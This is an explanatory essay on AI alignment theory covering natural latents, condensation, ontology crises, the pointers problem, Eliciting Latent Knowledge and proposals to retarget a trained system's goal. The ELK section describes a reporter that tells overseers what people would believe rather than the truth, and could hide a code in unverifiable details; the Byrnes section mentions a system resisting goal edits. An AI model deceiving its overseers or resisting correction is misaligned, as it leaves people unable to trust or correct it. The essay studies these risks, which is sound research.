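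More detectors solve the problem. If the mouse has ten equally good detectors and we treat them as two groups of five, each group leaves only about 0.008 bits of uncertainty about the cheese. This is why Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining observables into larger chunks. So whether a concept is natural depends partly on how much of the world counts as one observation.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that everything under consideration has in common, but different parts of a complicated scene share different things. Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with a whole system of concepts at once.

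Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) illustrates the idea with an information desk. Clerks answer questions using a library of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A guest may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, however much the library stores.

Ordinary compression wouldn't help here because it packs everything into one file that must be unpacked before use. If two subjects both use differential equations, it helps to put the equations in a separate notebook tagged for both, so that someone who asks about both subjects doesn't receive the equations twice. *Condensation and relevance* calls the resulting property local relevance, meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

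A maze has three cameras and three lamps, each lamp independently on or off with equal probability. Camera 1 sees lamps A and B, camera 2 sees A and C, and camera 3 sees B and C. The possible questions are what each camera shows. Here is the number of bits a clerk must fetch under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | One camera | Two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notebook for each camera | 2 | 4 | 6 |
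| One notebook for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A notebook for each lamp | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Only the notebooks about lamps do as well as possible on every question. In Eisenstat's probabilistic version, the notebooks are latent variables and their lengths are entropies. A notebook may also rely on any other notebook that the clerk always fetches with it, as a notebook on fluid mechanics might assume the one on differential equations. An arrangement is a perfect condensation if the total length of the notebooks fetched always equals the entropy of the answers, the minimum possible.

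Eisenstat proved that if two people condense the same questions perfectly, then for any group of those questions, the notebooks that bear on all of them contain the same information in both libraries. When the condensations are only nearly perfect, the theorem limits how many bits can be missing and allows for information that one person has put in a notebook with slightly different tags.

The lamp example also shows how condensation's assumptions differ from those of natural latents. No lamp is visible to all three cameras, so a latent that every camera determined would have to be constant and would explain nothing. The three cameras together therefore have no natural latent, although each pair has one. Condensation finds all three lamps at once. It also keeps information that bears on only one question, such as the weight of a single crumb, which a natural latent leaves out. But its assumption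 about Bob is stronger. Wentworth and Lorell allow him any latent that mediates, while Eisenstat's result requires both agents to have organised their information well.

Some data cannot be condensed perfectly, or even close to perfectly. Suppose three lamps are wired so that an even number of them is always on. Each lamp is on half the time, and any two are independent, but together they determine the third. If each lamp has its own notebook, a question about all three requires reading 3 bits, although the answer contains only 2. If we drop the third notebook and work out the third lamp from the other two, a question about that lamp alone requires reading 2 bits instead of 1. Condensation doesn't solve the problem with the two detectors either. The best simple arrangements waste 0.531 or 0.469 bits on some question, the same amounts by which the natural latents failed.

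Demski also doubts that the theory is a good model of thought. It leaves out how much computation is needed, and the rule that a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag seems artificial. If the clerks could choose more freely, they might store a separate compressed answer to each question, and no shared concepts would appear. He suggests that penalizing storage as well as retrieval might restore the shared concepts.

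*Research directions in condensation* (2026) addresses the mathematical restrictions by proposing a weaker condition, under which a concept must be recoverable from any sufficiently large set of the relevant observations instead of from each one. In its example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice drawn from a larger collection. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums can reveal the bias of each. The paper describes the example as artificial and calls for better ones.

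Even this condition can be too strict where concepts exist at many similar scales. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall shape and another its branches. Knowing the branches is part of knowing the shape, so it is unclear where one concept ends and the next begins. A random walk, a series of random steps left or right, has no natural divisions. One model might record the walker's position at the halfway point, then halfway through each half, and so on, while another uses different dividing points. No single position in the second model will match a given position in the first, but a few together will nearly determine it. Translating one concept may therefore require a small set of concepts from the other model, which is less convenient for an auditor but still useful.

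### Agreeing on what to predict

Both theories assume that the agents agree on how to divide up the observations and on their probabilities. Humans and AI systems often agree on neither. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the agents need to agree only about two parts of the world. A chess program and a beginner, for example, make very different predictions about who will win, but they could still agree about which piece is on which square.

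The division into observables is harder to get around. If Bob described the maze lamp by lamp instead of camera by camera, his three observables would be independent, and the only natural latent would be a constant. He could still understand Alice's concept of "lamp A", which for her is something that two pictures share, but only because it was already one of his observables. The theorem takes the division as given and doesn't show how to find the right one.

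*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that agents who agree only approximately can have very different natural latents. In its example, a channel transmits a million random bits. The output equals the input if the channel works, and is random and unrelated to the input if it is broken. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to its working. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he expects the output to be unrelated to the input. Each latent satisfies the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. By the usual measure, their beliefs are only 50 bits apart, but their latents differ by a million bits.

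A 50-bit disagreement is large in the sense that these agents hold opposite opinions with extreme confidence. If they watched the channel together, Bob would consider it equally likely to be working or broken after about 50 bits had arrived intact, and he would be as confident as Alice after 50 more. It is reasonable for him to change his concepts when he learns that the channel works. But 50 bits is only about six characters of text, so an agent's natural latents can change completely after a very short observation, and a previously accurate translation may stop being accurate.

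The same post offers a partial remedy. It constructs latents by redrawing each observable at random given the others, and proves that this construction changes by a limited amount when beliefs change. The limit is weak and gets weaker as the number of observables grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers another partial remedy. It shows that if a latent stays natural in a mixture of several models, whatever weight each model gets, it is natural in every one of them. This test would have exposed Bob's empty latent, which misses mediation by roughly half a million bits when the channel has even odds of working.

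### Concepts that depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that abstractions depend on the observer, rather than existing in the world to be discovered. Pressure is a good summary of a gas for an observer who cares about pistons, but not for one who cares about the location of a particular molecule.

Chaos weakens this objection in the molecule's case. Without extremely precise measurements, nobody can predict the molecule's later position better than the gas's pressure, volume and temperature allow. So even observers with very different interests must use the same summary or have no useful one. But this reply concedes part of the objection, because it depends on what the observers can measure. In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the observer affects the result through the choice of X₁ and X₂. Creatures that could measure every molecule would have different observables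 and might have different natural latents.

General intelligence may make an agent's concepts depend less on its senses and goals. An agent can build instruments to detect what its senses miss, as people did with infrared cameras. Wentworth's work on regulators also suggests that an agent that may later have to pursue many different goals must remember more about the world than any one goal requires. Two such agents could start with different senses and goals and still end up tracking many of the same things, though how many is an empirical question. A system could still have a lasting goal about something that nobody else has any reason to track, which is the case that most concerns an auditor.

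### What the early critique got right

Chan, Lang and Jenner examined the research programme two years before the translatability theorem appeared. They thought that several key claims lacked theoretical support. They could prove the telephone theorem rigorously, but had only a sketch of an argument that the information surviving in such chains is always redundant in Wentworth's sense. Wentworth told them that his proof of another claim, that redundancy gives probability distributions a particularly simple form, was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the claim itself was false. He largely accepted their point about missing support, and conceded that he had been too quick to assume that redundant information can always be summarised in a few numbers.

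The 2025 theorem answers part of this critique, with precise conditions, a proof in both directions and explicit error bounds. But it provides no evidence that ordinary human concepts satisfy those conditions, or that trained networks have latents of the required kind.

Another of their criticisms, that the results do not address how a system encodes an abstraction, still applies in full. If Bob's latent determines Alice's, then a function from his to hers exists, but it may be impossible to find or compute in practice. For example, Bob could store an encrypted copy of the first crumb's description. The copy would mediate between the crumbs and determine the kind of cheese, but Alice couldn't read it without the key. There is no obvious reason a network would encrypt its concepts, but the theorem does not rule it out. Wentworth hopes to use shared concepts to redirect what a trained system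 pursues, which requires finding where the concept is stored.

### Do trained networks converge?

If the hypothesis is true, separately trained networks should develop similar internal representations. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found the evidence mixed. Different image networks often had similar circuits and learnt to classify examples in a similar order. But in 2015, Li and colleagues had found some features that appeared in one network and not in others. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks learning the same mathematical task developed different representations, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order.

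Something similar is true of animals. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle. These neurons form pinwheel patterns in the visual cortex of some species but not others, so species can converge on what to detect without arranging the neurons in the same way.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, published by Huh and colleagues in 2024, strengthened the case for convergence. Wentworth and Lorell cite it, along with the success of merging networks and grafting part of one onto another, as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

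*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) suggests one theoretical reason why this might happen. It considers two models that make the same predictions across a range of settings. It assumes that the observations contain enough information to recover the latents, and that the latents' probabilities vary sufficiently from one setting to another. Under these and some further conditions, it proves that certain latents in one model correspond one to one with latents in the other, apart from their order and the scale on which each is measured. The remaining latents match only as a group. The proof relies on variety in the data, whereas Wentworth and Lorell rely on redundancy. The result is of limited help to an auditor if the concept belongs to the group, because the theorem then doesn't determine which combination of the other model's latents corresponds to it.

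Even where networks represent the same thing, they may use it differently. In Ma and Rui's study of couplets, a probe could predict the rhyme at the line break in several models, but only Gemma-3-27B made much use of that information.

High similarity between two networks also doesn't guarantee that a goal can be translated from one to the other. Researchers commonly measure similarity by checking whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. Suppose two networks each represent the world with 100 independent features that vary equally. They share 99 of them, and the first network's remaining feature is unrelated to anything in the second. Across pairs of inputs, the squared distances in the two networks have a correlation of 0.99. But if that remaining feature distinguishes real cheese from a picture of cheese, a goal that depends on the distinction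 can't be translated into the second network's features.

A low score can be just as misleading. If the networks share all 100 features but one of them stores a single feature at 100 times the usual scale, the correlation falls to about 0.10, even though each network's representation still determines the other's exactly. To show that a particular concept translates, researchers have to test that concept, preferably on inputs where it varies independently of whatever usually accompanies it.

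## Connecting a goal to the right concept

Translating a concept into an AI system's terms doesn't give the system a goal. A person can understand exactly what a stamp collector wants and have no interest in stamps. Similarly, a mouse's network may represent cheese in a form that people can translate, while the mouse heads for the corner. Anyone who wants a system to pursue something must therefore ask whether its world model contains anything that matches the human concept, and what makes its goal refer to that thing rather than to something that usually comes with it.

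### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argued that the first question is harder than it looks. He idealised people as maximisers of expected utility and started from three premises about them.

1. People care about things in the world, not about their own estimates of them. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be happy, even if they will never find out. A convincing lie would not give them what they want.
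2. Those things are latent variables in people's world models. Light reaches the eye, and the person infers a tree or a happy face from it. The inference can be wrong, since a smile may be a grimace, and no amount of reasoning about the light would always settle the matter.
3. An AI system with a better model may have no variable that matches. People can be mistaken about what the world contains.

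Under the first premise, a person's utility depends on the real world, but under the second, the inputs to their utility function are variables that exist only in their model. An AI system that adopts the person's model inherits their mistakes, but if it keeps its own model, the utility function may have no inputs.

In Wentworth's main example, an AI system shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks which world is better. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a country that the person rarely hears about. If one picture in 1,000 would reveal the genocide and the person sees 20, the chance of noticing it is about 2 per cent. The person will therefore almost always rank the worlds as equal, despite strongly preferring the one without the genocide. When a picture does show a mass grave, it will probably come from a news broadcast, and the person will rank that world low.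 A system that learns from these rankings may infer that people object to mass graves in the news and that an unreported genocide is acceptable.

The person could rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures, but would then have to predict what each action would do. Some actions might not fit into the person's model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Watching the person's behaviour would not reveal everything they care about, such as the welfare of strangers whose lives their choices don't affect.

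Wentworth did not claim that every concept matches something in the world. Probably nothing corresponds to a ghost or a perpetual motion machine. "Tree" does have a match because the pattern recurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn about other trees by examining one. Even an alien could use the concept to make predictions. Natural latents later gave this idea a precise form.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separated the two questions. He called the first the ontology mismatch problem and the second the compressed pointer problem. The second concerns how a small amount of information, such as a score used in training, can direct a system towards values that nobody has written out in full.

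### Carrying a goal into a new model

The mismatch can also arise within a single agent when it replaces its own world model. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose utility function U ranks the states of an old model, and which then finds a new model that predicts better. His solution is a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(o | s) is the probability it gives to old state o when the new state is s. The new state's utility is the average

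U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o)

To choose the map, de Blanc compares how the two models behave and ignores what their states are called. Each model has a table T for every action, with the probability of each next state, and a table A with the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A second map ψ goes from old states to new ones. The two maps are good if each model can do the other's work. For example, one should be able to translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the next state, and translate the prediction back. De Blanc looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

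Σ D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, and the sums run over actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the states. It measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first, and is zero when they are the same.

Suppose the mouse is watching a box. Its old model has two states, "cheese" and "no cheese", with utilities of 1 and 0. The cheese detector is on 90 per cent of the time if there is cheese and 10 per cent of the time if there isn't. The new model also has two states, but they are just called s and t. The detector is on 10 per cent of the time in s and 90 per cent of the time in t. The mouse can only wait, and waiting doesn't change the state in either model.

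| Map | Mismatch in transitions | Mismatch in sensor readings | Utility of s | Utility of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s to "no cheese", t to "cheese" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s to "cheese", t to "no cheese" | 0 | 7.03 | 1 | 0 |

The second map gets the detector wrong in all four comparisons, with an error of 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.76 nats, in each. The first map has no error, so the mouse now wants t without having been told what t was.

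The method can fail even in a world this small. If the detector were on half the time in every state, both maps would have a mismatch of zero, so the method could not identify the right one. Or suppose the new model has three states, "real cheese", "plastic cheese" and "empty", and plastic sets off the detector as often as cheese does. The best map then sends both real and plastic cheese to "cheese", and the mouse values them equally. The old goal did not specify how to value plastic cheese, because the old model did not distinguish it from real cheese.

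De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. The best result from ten runs of a simple search mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wanted to be at the right-hand end. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

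Colthurst (2013) objected that the translated utility may not be what the agent would want. Suppose the agent wants to get as far as possible along a line that it believes has positions 0 to 9. It then learns that the line has 100 positions, ten for each old one. If each new position maps to the old one that contained it, positions 90 to 99 all have a utility of 9, and an agent at 90 has no reason to continue. A commenter replied that the map can be probabilistic, so the utility need not jump between one group of ten and the next. De Blanc's corridor supports this reply. If the four old squares had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, his map would give the five new ones about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

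Colthurst's broader point still holds. An agent that is cautious about risking one resource may discover a second, and its old utility function won't determine how cautious to be with it. Its designer therefore has to give it preferences about how to extend its preferences, which Colthurst called meta-preferences.

### The person who valued ghosts

Ghosts test what happens when the old concept has no counterpart. At first there seems to be no difficulty, because if there are no ghosts, none of them can be unhappy. Demski agrees that this is often good enough, and adds that some people's beliefs already include what they would do if they learnt the truth. He makes the case harder by imagining someone who tries above all to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and for whom this is the reason to be honest, to work hard and not to murder relatives. On learning that there are no ghosts, this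 person could react in at least three ways:

- keep the values and drop the explanation, so that lying is still wrong;
- drop every value that the ghosts explained, and keep only things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing;
- keep some of those values and not others, perhaps by asking which ones they would have come to hold anyway.

De Blanc's method gives a fourth answer. Suppose the old model predicted good harvests in 90 per cent of years when the ghosts are content and 10 per cent of years when they are angry. The new model gives the same percentages for wet and dry years. The calculation is the same as for the mouse's box, so the method maps wet years to contented ghosts, and the person ends up caring about rainfall. This preserves the ghosts' role in predicting harvests, but the person valued their ancestors' happiness for its own sake. If honesty also pleased the ghosts in the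 old model, the fit will be worse, since honesty doesn't bring rain, but the method will still return the best map it can find, however poor. Demski would prefer a method that fails gracefully when there is no good translation.

He thinks the person needs philosophical help to choose among the reactions and may have good reason to distrust their first response. An AI system that perfectly predicted that response and acted on it could therefore still get the person's values wrong.

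Demski also considers the less exotic case of depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition but many psychologists regard as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI system might understand all the symptoms and have no variable for depression, yet be helping people who can think of it only as one thing. It should not aim to convince them that depression has been cured, nor should it discard its better model. Demski suggests that the system use whichever model people believe tracks depression best, which need not be their own. People already do this when they trust a distinguished psychiatrist more than themselves to judge how depressed someone is. This leaves the choice of translation to the people whose values are at stake, but it depends on their ability to tell a trustworthy expert from a merely persuasive one.

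### The diamond maximiser

Ghosts are a hard case partly because they don't exist. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, considers the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which seems as clear as a goal can be. A diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bound to four others. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build a world model in which every atom has a type, with 6 for carbon, and the utility function counts the type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms. Then the system runs experiments that reveal nuclear and quantum physics.

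What it does next depends on which models it can consider. If they all describe a world made of indivisible atoms, its best explanation of the experiments will be that an enormous computer, made of such atoms, is simulating a quantum universe and controlling what the system's camera shows. It will then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and nobody knows what behaviour that would produce.

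If the system can adopt nuclear physics, it faces what Arbital calls the utility rebinding problem. Common sense suggests that "carbon" should now mean a nucleus with six protons, but the utility function still counts objects of type 6, and the new model may have none. Arbital reports that there is no candidate formula for this change. De Blanc's map is arguably one, since six-proton nuclei behave in the new model much as carbon atoms did in the old, but it applies only to models small enough to list state by state.

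Even a successful map would leave open whether the system should count carbon-14 atoms, which form the same bonds as ordinary carbon but have two extra neutrons. The old goal doesn't determine the answer, because the old model had no neutrons.

A system could run into this problem long before it discovered any new physics, by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds. It could ask its programmers what to do, but it would need a concept of "programmer" to find them. If that concept also refers to carbon atoms, a change of model could break the concept too.

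### What labelled examples leave open

So far we have assumed that somebody wrote the goal in terms of a known model. A neural network's model has no labelled states, so the natural approach is to train the network with examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows why examples may not determine which concept the system learns.

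"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. In some sequences, a thief replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, and the predicted video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense also predict what the thief will do. The trainers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

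At least two reporters would do perfectly on those cases. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond's location and reports it. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when something has happened that a person couldn't detect, and the training data contain no such cases because nobody could label them. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 videos out of 10,000, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,980.

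One remedy is to collect better data by having a person secretly stage a theft that would fool other people and then label it correctly. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer careful enough to check for every trick a human could devise. Such a reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human knows.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also looked for ways to favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data. In early 2022, ARC held a contest for proposals from others. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* records 197 entries and $274,000 in awards. The first two ideas below come from the report and the other two from the contest.

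| Idea | Why it might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complicated reporters | The simulator must contain a model of how people reason | The predictor's model may be so large that translating it is more complicated still |
| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Reasoning as a person would may be quick on the training questions |
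| Reward answers that help another AI system reconstruct the predictor's activations | True answers carry information about the activations | The reporter can hide a code in details that people can't check |
| Require similar answers for similar activations | The simulator's answer flips abruptly when tampering becomes just too fast to see | A small change in activations may mean a large change in the world, like adding "not" to a sentence |

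ARC wanted a method that would work however capable AI systems became, so a counterexample only had to be possible, not likely. The failures therefore show that good performance on labelled examples is not enough to rule out a human simulator, but they don't imply that ordinary training usually produces one.

In its 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped for significant progress within a year. After the contest, ARC turned to the more basic mathematical question of how to formalise the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to connect them. It described this open problem as central to its approach at the time. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders of 2026 use something close to the third idea in the table. They have been useful to auditors, but their texts contain false claims, so they fall short of ARC's standard.

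### What a shared concept settles

Natural latents help with the first question, since a human concept that meets their conditions has a match in any system that explains the same observations and makes the same predictions about them. They help much less with the second. A system that predicts both the vault and its owners may well have one latent for where the diamond is and another for where people think it is. Both could be natural, because the diamond's location explains many of its physical traces, and people's beliefs about its location explain many things they say and do. If the two latents agree in every labelled example, the examples can't determine which one the goal refers to.

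The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a translation preserves what people care about. Suppose the harvests in two fields always fail together. The villagers believe this happens exactly when the ghosts are angry, and the AI system believes it happens exactly when there is a drought. The harvests are independent given either latent, and either field is enough to determine each latent. Both latents are therefore natural, and the theorem guarantees a perfect translation between the ghosts' anger and drought. The translation preserves all the information in the villagers' concept, but not its connection to their ancestors, whom they cared about.

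### Harm and consent

People want AI systems to avoid harm and respect consent, but researchers disagree about whether a different kind of mind would share these concepts. The case against is that people draw the boundaries of these concepts according to what they care about. Arbital gives the example of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of somebody we should care about a great deal. Scientists could agree completely about the sizes of its brain regions, its capacity for empathy and its lack of recursive language without settling the question. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities is also deciding, perhaps unintentionally, how much chimpanzees matter.

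Consent raises the same difficulty. A patient in severe pain signs a consent form after a ten-minute explanation and remembers half of what she was told. People may agree on these facts but disagree about whether she consented, because they disagree about how much understanding and freedom consent should require. An AI system whose goals did not include protecting what consent protects could predict her heartbeat, signature and recovery without adopting any particular threshold for consent.

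There is good reason to expect capable systems to have some concept of consent, because a system that predicts patients, doctors and judges has to represent what they will count as consent. Many people's judgements overlap, so there may be a natural latent behind them even if nothing outside human life corresponds to it. But a concept learnt in this way may be what people would call consent on the evidence they have, which is what the human simulator would report. By that standard, a patient whose doctor deceived her would count as having consented if nobody ever found out.

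Another argument for optimism is that values are less arbitrary than they look. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people can predict one another's values about things that have never come up, because most values serve more basic ones, such as health. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, for example, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He calculates the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person values. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to someone, not having it is worth 0, and a vaccination lowers the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The vaccination is then worth −0.5 − (−2), or 1.5, even if the person has never thought about vaccines. On this view, an AI system wouldn't need an example of every kind of harm. It could infer that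 an unprecedented catastrophe is harmful from its effects on things people already value.

This argument is strongest where people's basic values are clear and their beliefs are true. It doesn't determine how much a chimpanzee's interests matter in themselves. It also bases derived values on the person's own world model, which may be false. If someone values honesty only because it pleases the ghosts, then removing the ghosts from the model reduces the value of honesty to zero. That is the second of Demski's three reactions, and many people would consider it the worst. In a similar case, De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe that smoking is nearly harmless.

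The optimists and pessimists are partly talking about different cases. Stabbing a stranger is harm on anyone's account, and the optimists' arguments make it plausible that a capable system would recognise it as harm. The pessimists' best examples are borderline cases. Arbital suggests handling the two kinds of case separately, so that a system would first learn to count ordinary carbon and then identify the doubtful cases and ask about them.

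How far that would help depends on how hard the system optimises. Demski assumes that an approximate account of human values is almost never good enough for a system to optimise, which is a form of Goodhart's law. An assistant that only has to refuse requests to injure people can manage with a vague concept of harm. But a system that searches millions of plans for the one with the lowest "harm" score is likely to choose a plan that scores well because its concept of harm differs from ours, and it may have no doubts to raise with anyone.

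## Changing the goal of a trained system

When a developer trains a system on scores or labelled examples, the training algorithm determines which of the concepts that fit the data the system will pursue. If the developer could find the latent for the diamond's location inside the vault's network, she could make it the goal directly, without needing an example that distinguishes the location from people's beliefs about it. Several researchers have proposed methods in which the system first learns about the world by whatever means work best, and its designers then choose its goal from the concepts it has learnt.

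### Retargeting the search

The best-known proposal is from Wentworth's (2022) *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, with the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal assumes that the system has an internal concept for whatever its designers want it to pursue, and that it has developed a general-purpose search process, a part that takes a target as input and plans how to reach it.

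The simplest example is the mouse that has a map and a procedure for searching it. Suppose it heads for the top right corner, but its designers want it to go to the cheese.

1. Researchers find the search procedure. It is the computation that runs in the same way wherever the mouse is going, and that ends in a route.
2. They find the slot that holds the procedure's target, which at present contains "top right corner".
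3. They find the mouse's concept of cheese, which it may have even if it has never pursued any.
4. They write that concept into the slot. The mouse's map and its skill at avoiding dead ends stay as they were, and the next route it works out leads to the cheese.

A search procedure often calls itself to solve part of a problem. If the cheese is behind a locked door, the mouse must first search for a route to the key. Overwriting the target of every search with "cheese" would stop the mouse from fetching the key, so Wentworth would change only the outermost search's target and let the mouse set its own subgoals.

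The third step may be harder than looking through a list. If the mouse has no concept of cheese but does have "yellow" and "edible", the researchers have to build the target out of those. "Yellow and edible" also covers bananas and custard, so the description needs more terms to exclude them. The further a network's concepts are from human ones, the longer such a description gets. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, a 2024 attempt to find a goal inside a small network, treats this as a difficult problem, separate from finding the slot.

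If all the steps work, they solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its designers chose. They don't solve outer alignment, which is choosing a good goal. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in a network's concepts than "human values". He also expects that researchers would have to retarget a system repeatedly during training, starting when its search is only partly formed, so that it never gets the chance to act on a bad goal. Even then, he does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

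### Wentworth's plans of 2023 and 2025

Retargeting is the last step of the research plan that Wentworth updates each year. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), the first step is to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, so that tools for reading networks work reliably. Researchers would then look for a good target among a system's concepts and retarget the system's search toward it.

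Wentworth would not start editing straight away. ROME, an editing method, changes single facts in a language model, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, by slightly adjusting the weights. Wentworth says that such edits don't work robustly because the parts they adjust respond to several unrelated things. In his view, this happens because researchers have picked something easy to measure, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, and assumed it is the network's unit of meaning. He thinks they first have to discover the real units, which requires a theory of abstraction.

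In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months working on an image editor based on their theory. It was meant to alter natural latents inside an image-generating network to make changes such as moving one person's head. It did not work very well, and they later called the project a major mistake, mainly because they had learnt so little from its failure.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps retargeting as the aim. It describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and reports that the search for the next one is "wide open". The theory can help identify which information about the world a mind should track, but it offers much less guidance on how to represent that information. Steps 2 and 3 depend on knowing how a network stores it, and Wentworth knows of no result that explains this. A commenter on the update doubts the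 plan because concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours.

### Attaching value to a concept

Wentworth's proposal requires the system to contain a search process with a target. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems modelled on the brain might work, proposes changing a different part of the system. Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, considers model-based reinforcement learners, which have a world model and a separate value function that estimates how good each thought or plan is. Designers would edit the value function and leave the planning alone.

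He introduces the idea with a person who hears someone they admire enormously declare that the moon is wonderful. From then on, anything that involves the moon appeals to them, including watching it and going there. In his simplified account, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

V(thought) = Σ w(c) v(c)

Here v(c) is the value of concept c and w(c) is its share of the thought. Suppose the mouse starts with a value of 1 for the corner, 0.2 for cheese and 0 for everything else. Its designers then set the value of cheese to 1 and all other values to 0.

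| Thought | Concepts and their shares | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the corner | Corner 0.7, walking 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Walk to the cheese | Cheese 0.7, walking 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Hang up a picture of cheese | Cheese 0.4, picture 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The edit makes the mouse go to the cheese, but it also makes a picture of cheese attractive, much as the moon-loving agent in Byrnes's example might collect moon-themed trading cards. Byrnes argues that such an agent would still not deceive itself, because it would judge the plan "make myself believe this paper circle is the moon" by its current values, and it currently knows that the circle is not the moon. That seems right for outright delusion, but a value attached to a concept still spreads to everything that brings the concept to mind, so it is less specific than a goal about the world.

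Byrnes uses "human flourishing" as an example of a concept for an advanced AI system. The designers could let the system watch videos, note which activations appear when somebody says those words, and give that pattern a very high value. Byrnes concedes that the pattern might mean "a person saying 'human flourishing'", so he would study it further before using it. Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes's, describes a more direct way to find the pattern in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*. The designers would evoke the concept in the system and set the connections from the active representation to the value function.

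Byrnes raises most of the difficulties himself. If the system values nothing except the goal, it may neglect to recharge its batteries, because only a very good planner would work out every time that recharging serves human flourishing. He would therefore let value spread from the goal to steps that have proved useful. The system might then come to care about those steps for their own sake and eventually favour them over the goal. The designers also have to make the edit after the system has learnt the concept but before it is able and willing to resist. He called the plan mediocre in its title and claimed only that he had no strong reason to believe it would fail. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, he says the plan has severe issues that may or may not be solvable.

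### Choosing a goal or rewarding one

Herd (2024), in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, groups these two proposals with a third: telling an agent built on a language model its goal in words. He compares this category to explaining kindness to an alien. If we showed the alien many examples of people helping one another, it might conclude that we meant charity. But if we could read its mind, we could wait until it was thinking of kindness and say "that!"

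His main argument is that learning to predict produces better concepts than learning from reward. A network trained to predict a 10,000-pixel picture receives an error for each pixel, while a network trained on reward receives a single number. Designers who choose a goal after training a network to predict therefore have better concepts to choose from. He doesn't count Anthropic's constitutional AI as an alternative to reward training, because it uses written principles to train the model's behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning.

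| Method | What the designer specifies | What must be true of the system | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training | A score for each piece of behaviour | Training happens to produce the intended goal, and not another that earns the same score | Skilled pursuit of the wrong thing once circumstances change |
| Retargeting the search | A concept to write into the target slot | It has a general search, a replaceable target and a matching concept | No change in behaviour, a loss of ability, or pursuit of a neighbouring concept |
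| Byrnes's plan | A high value for one concept | It has a separate value function, and learns the concept before it can resist | Attraction to things that merely recall the concept, or a slow drift away from it |
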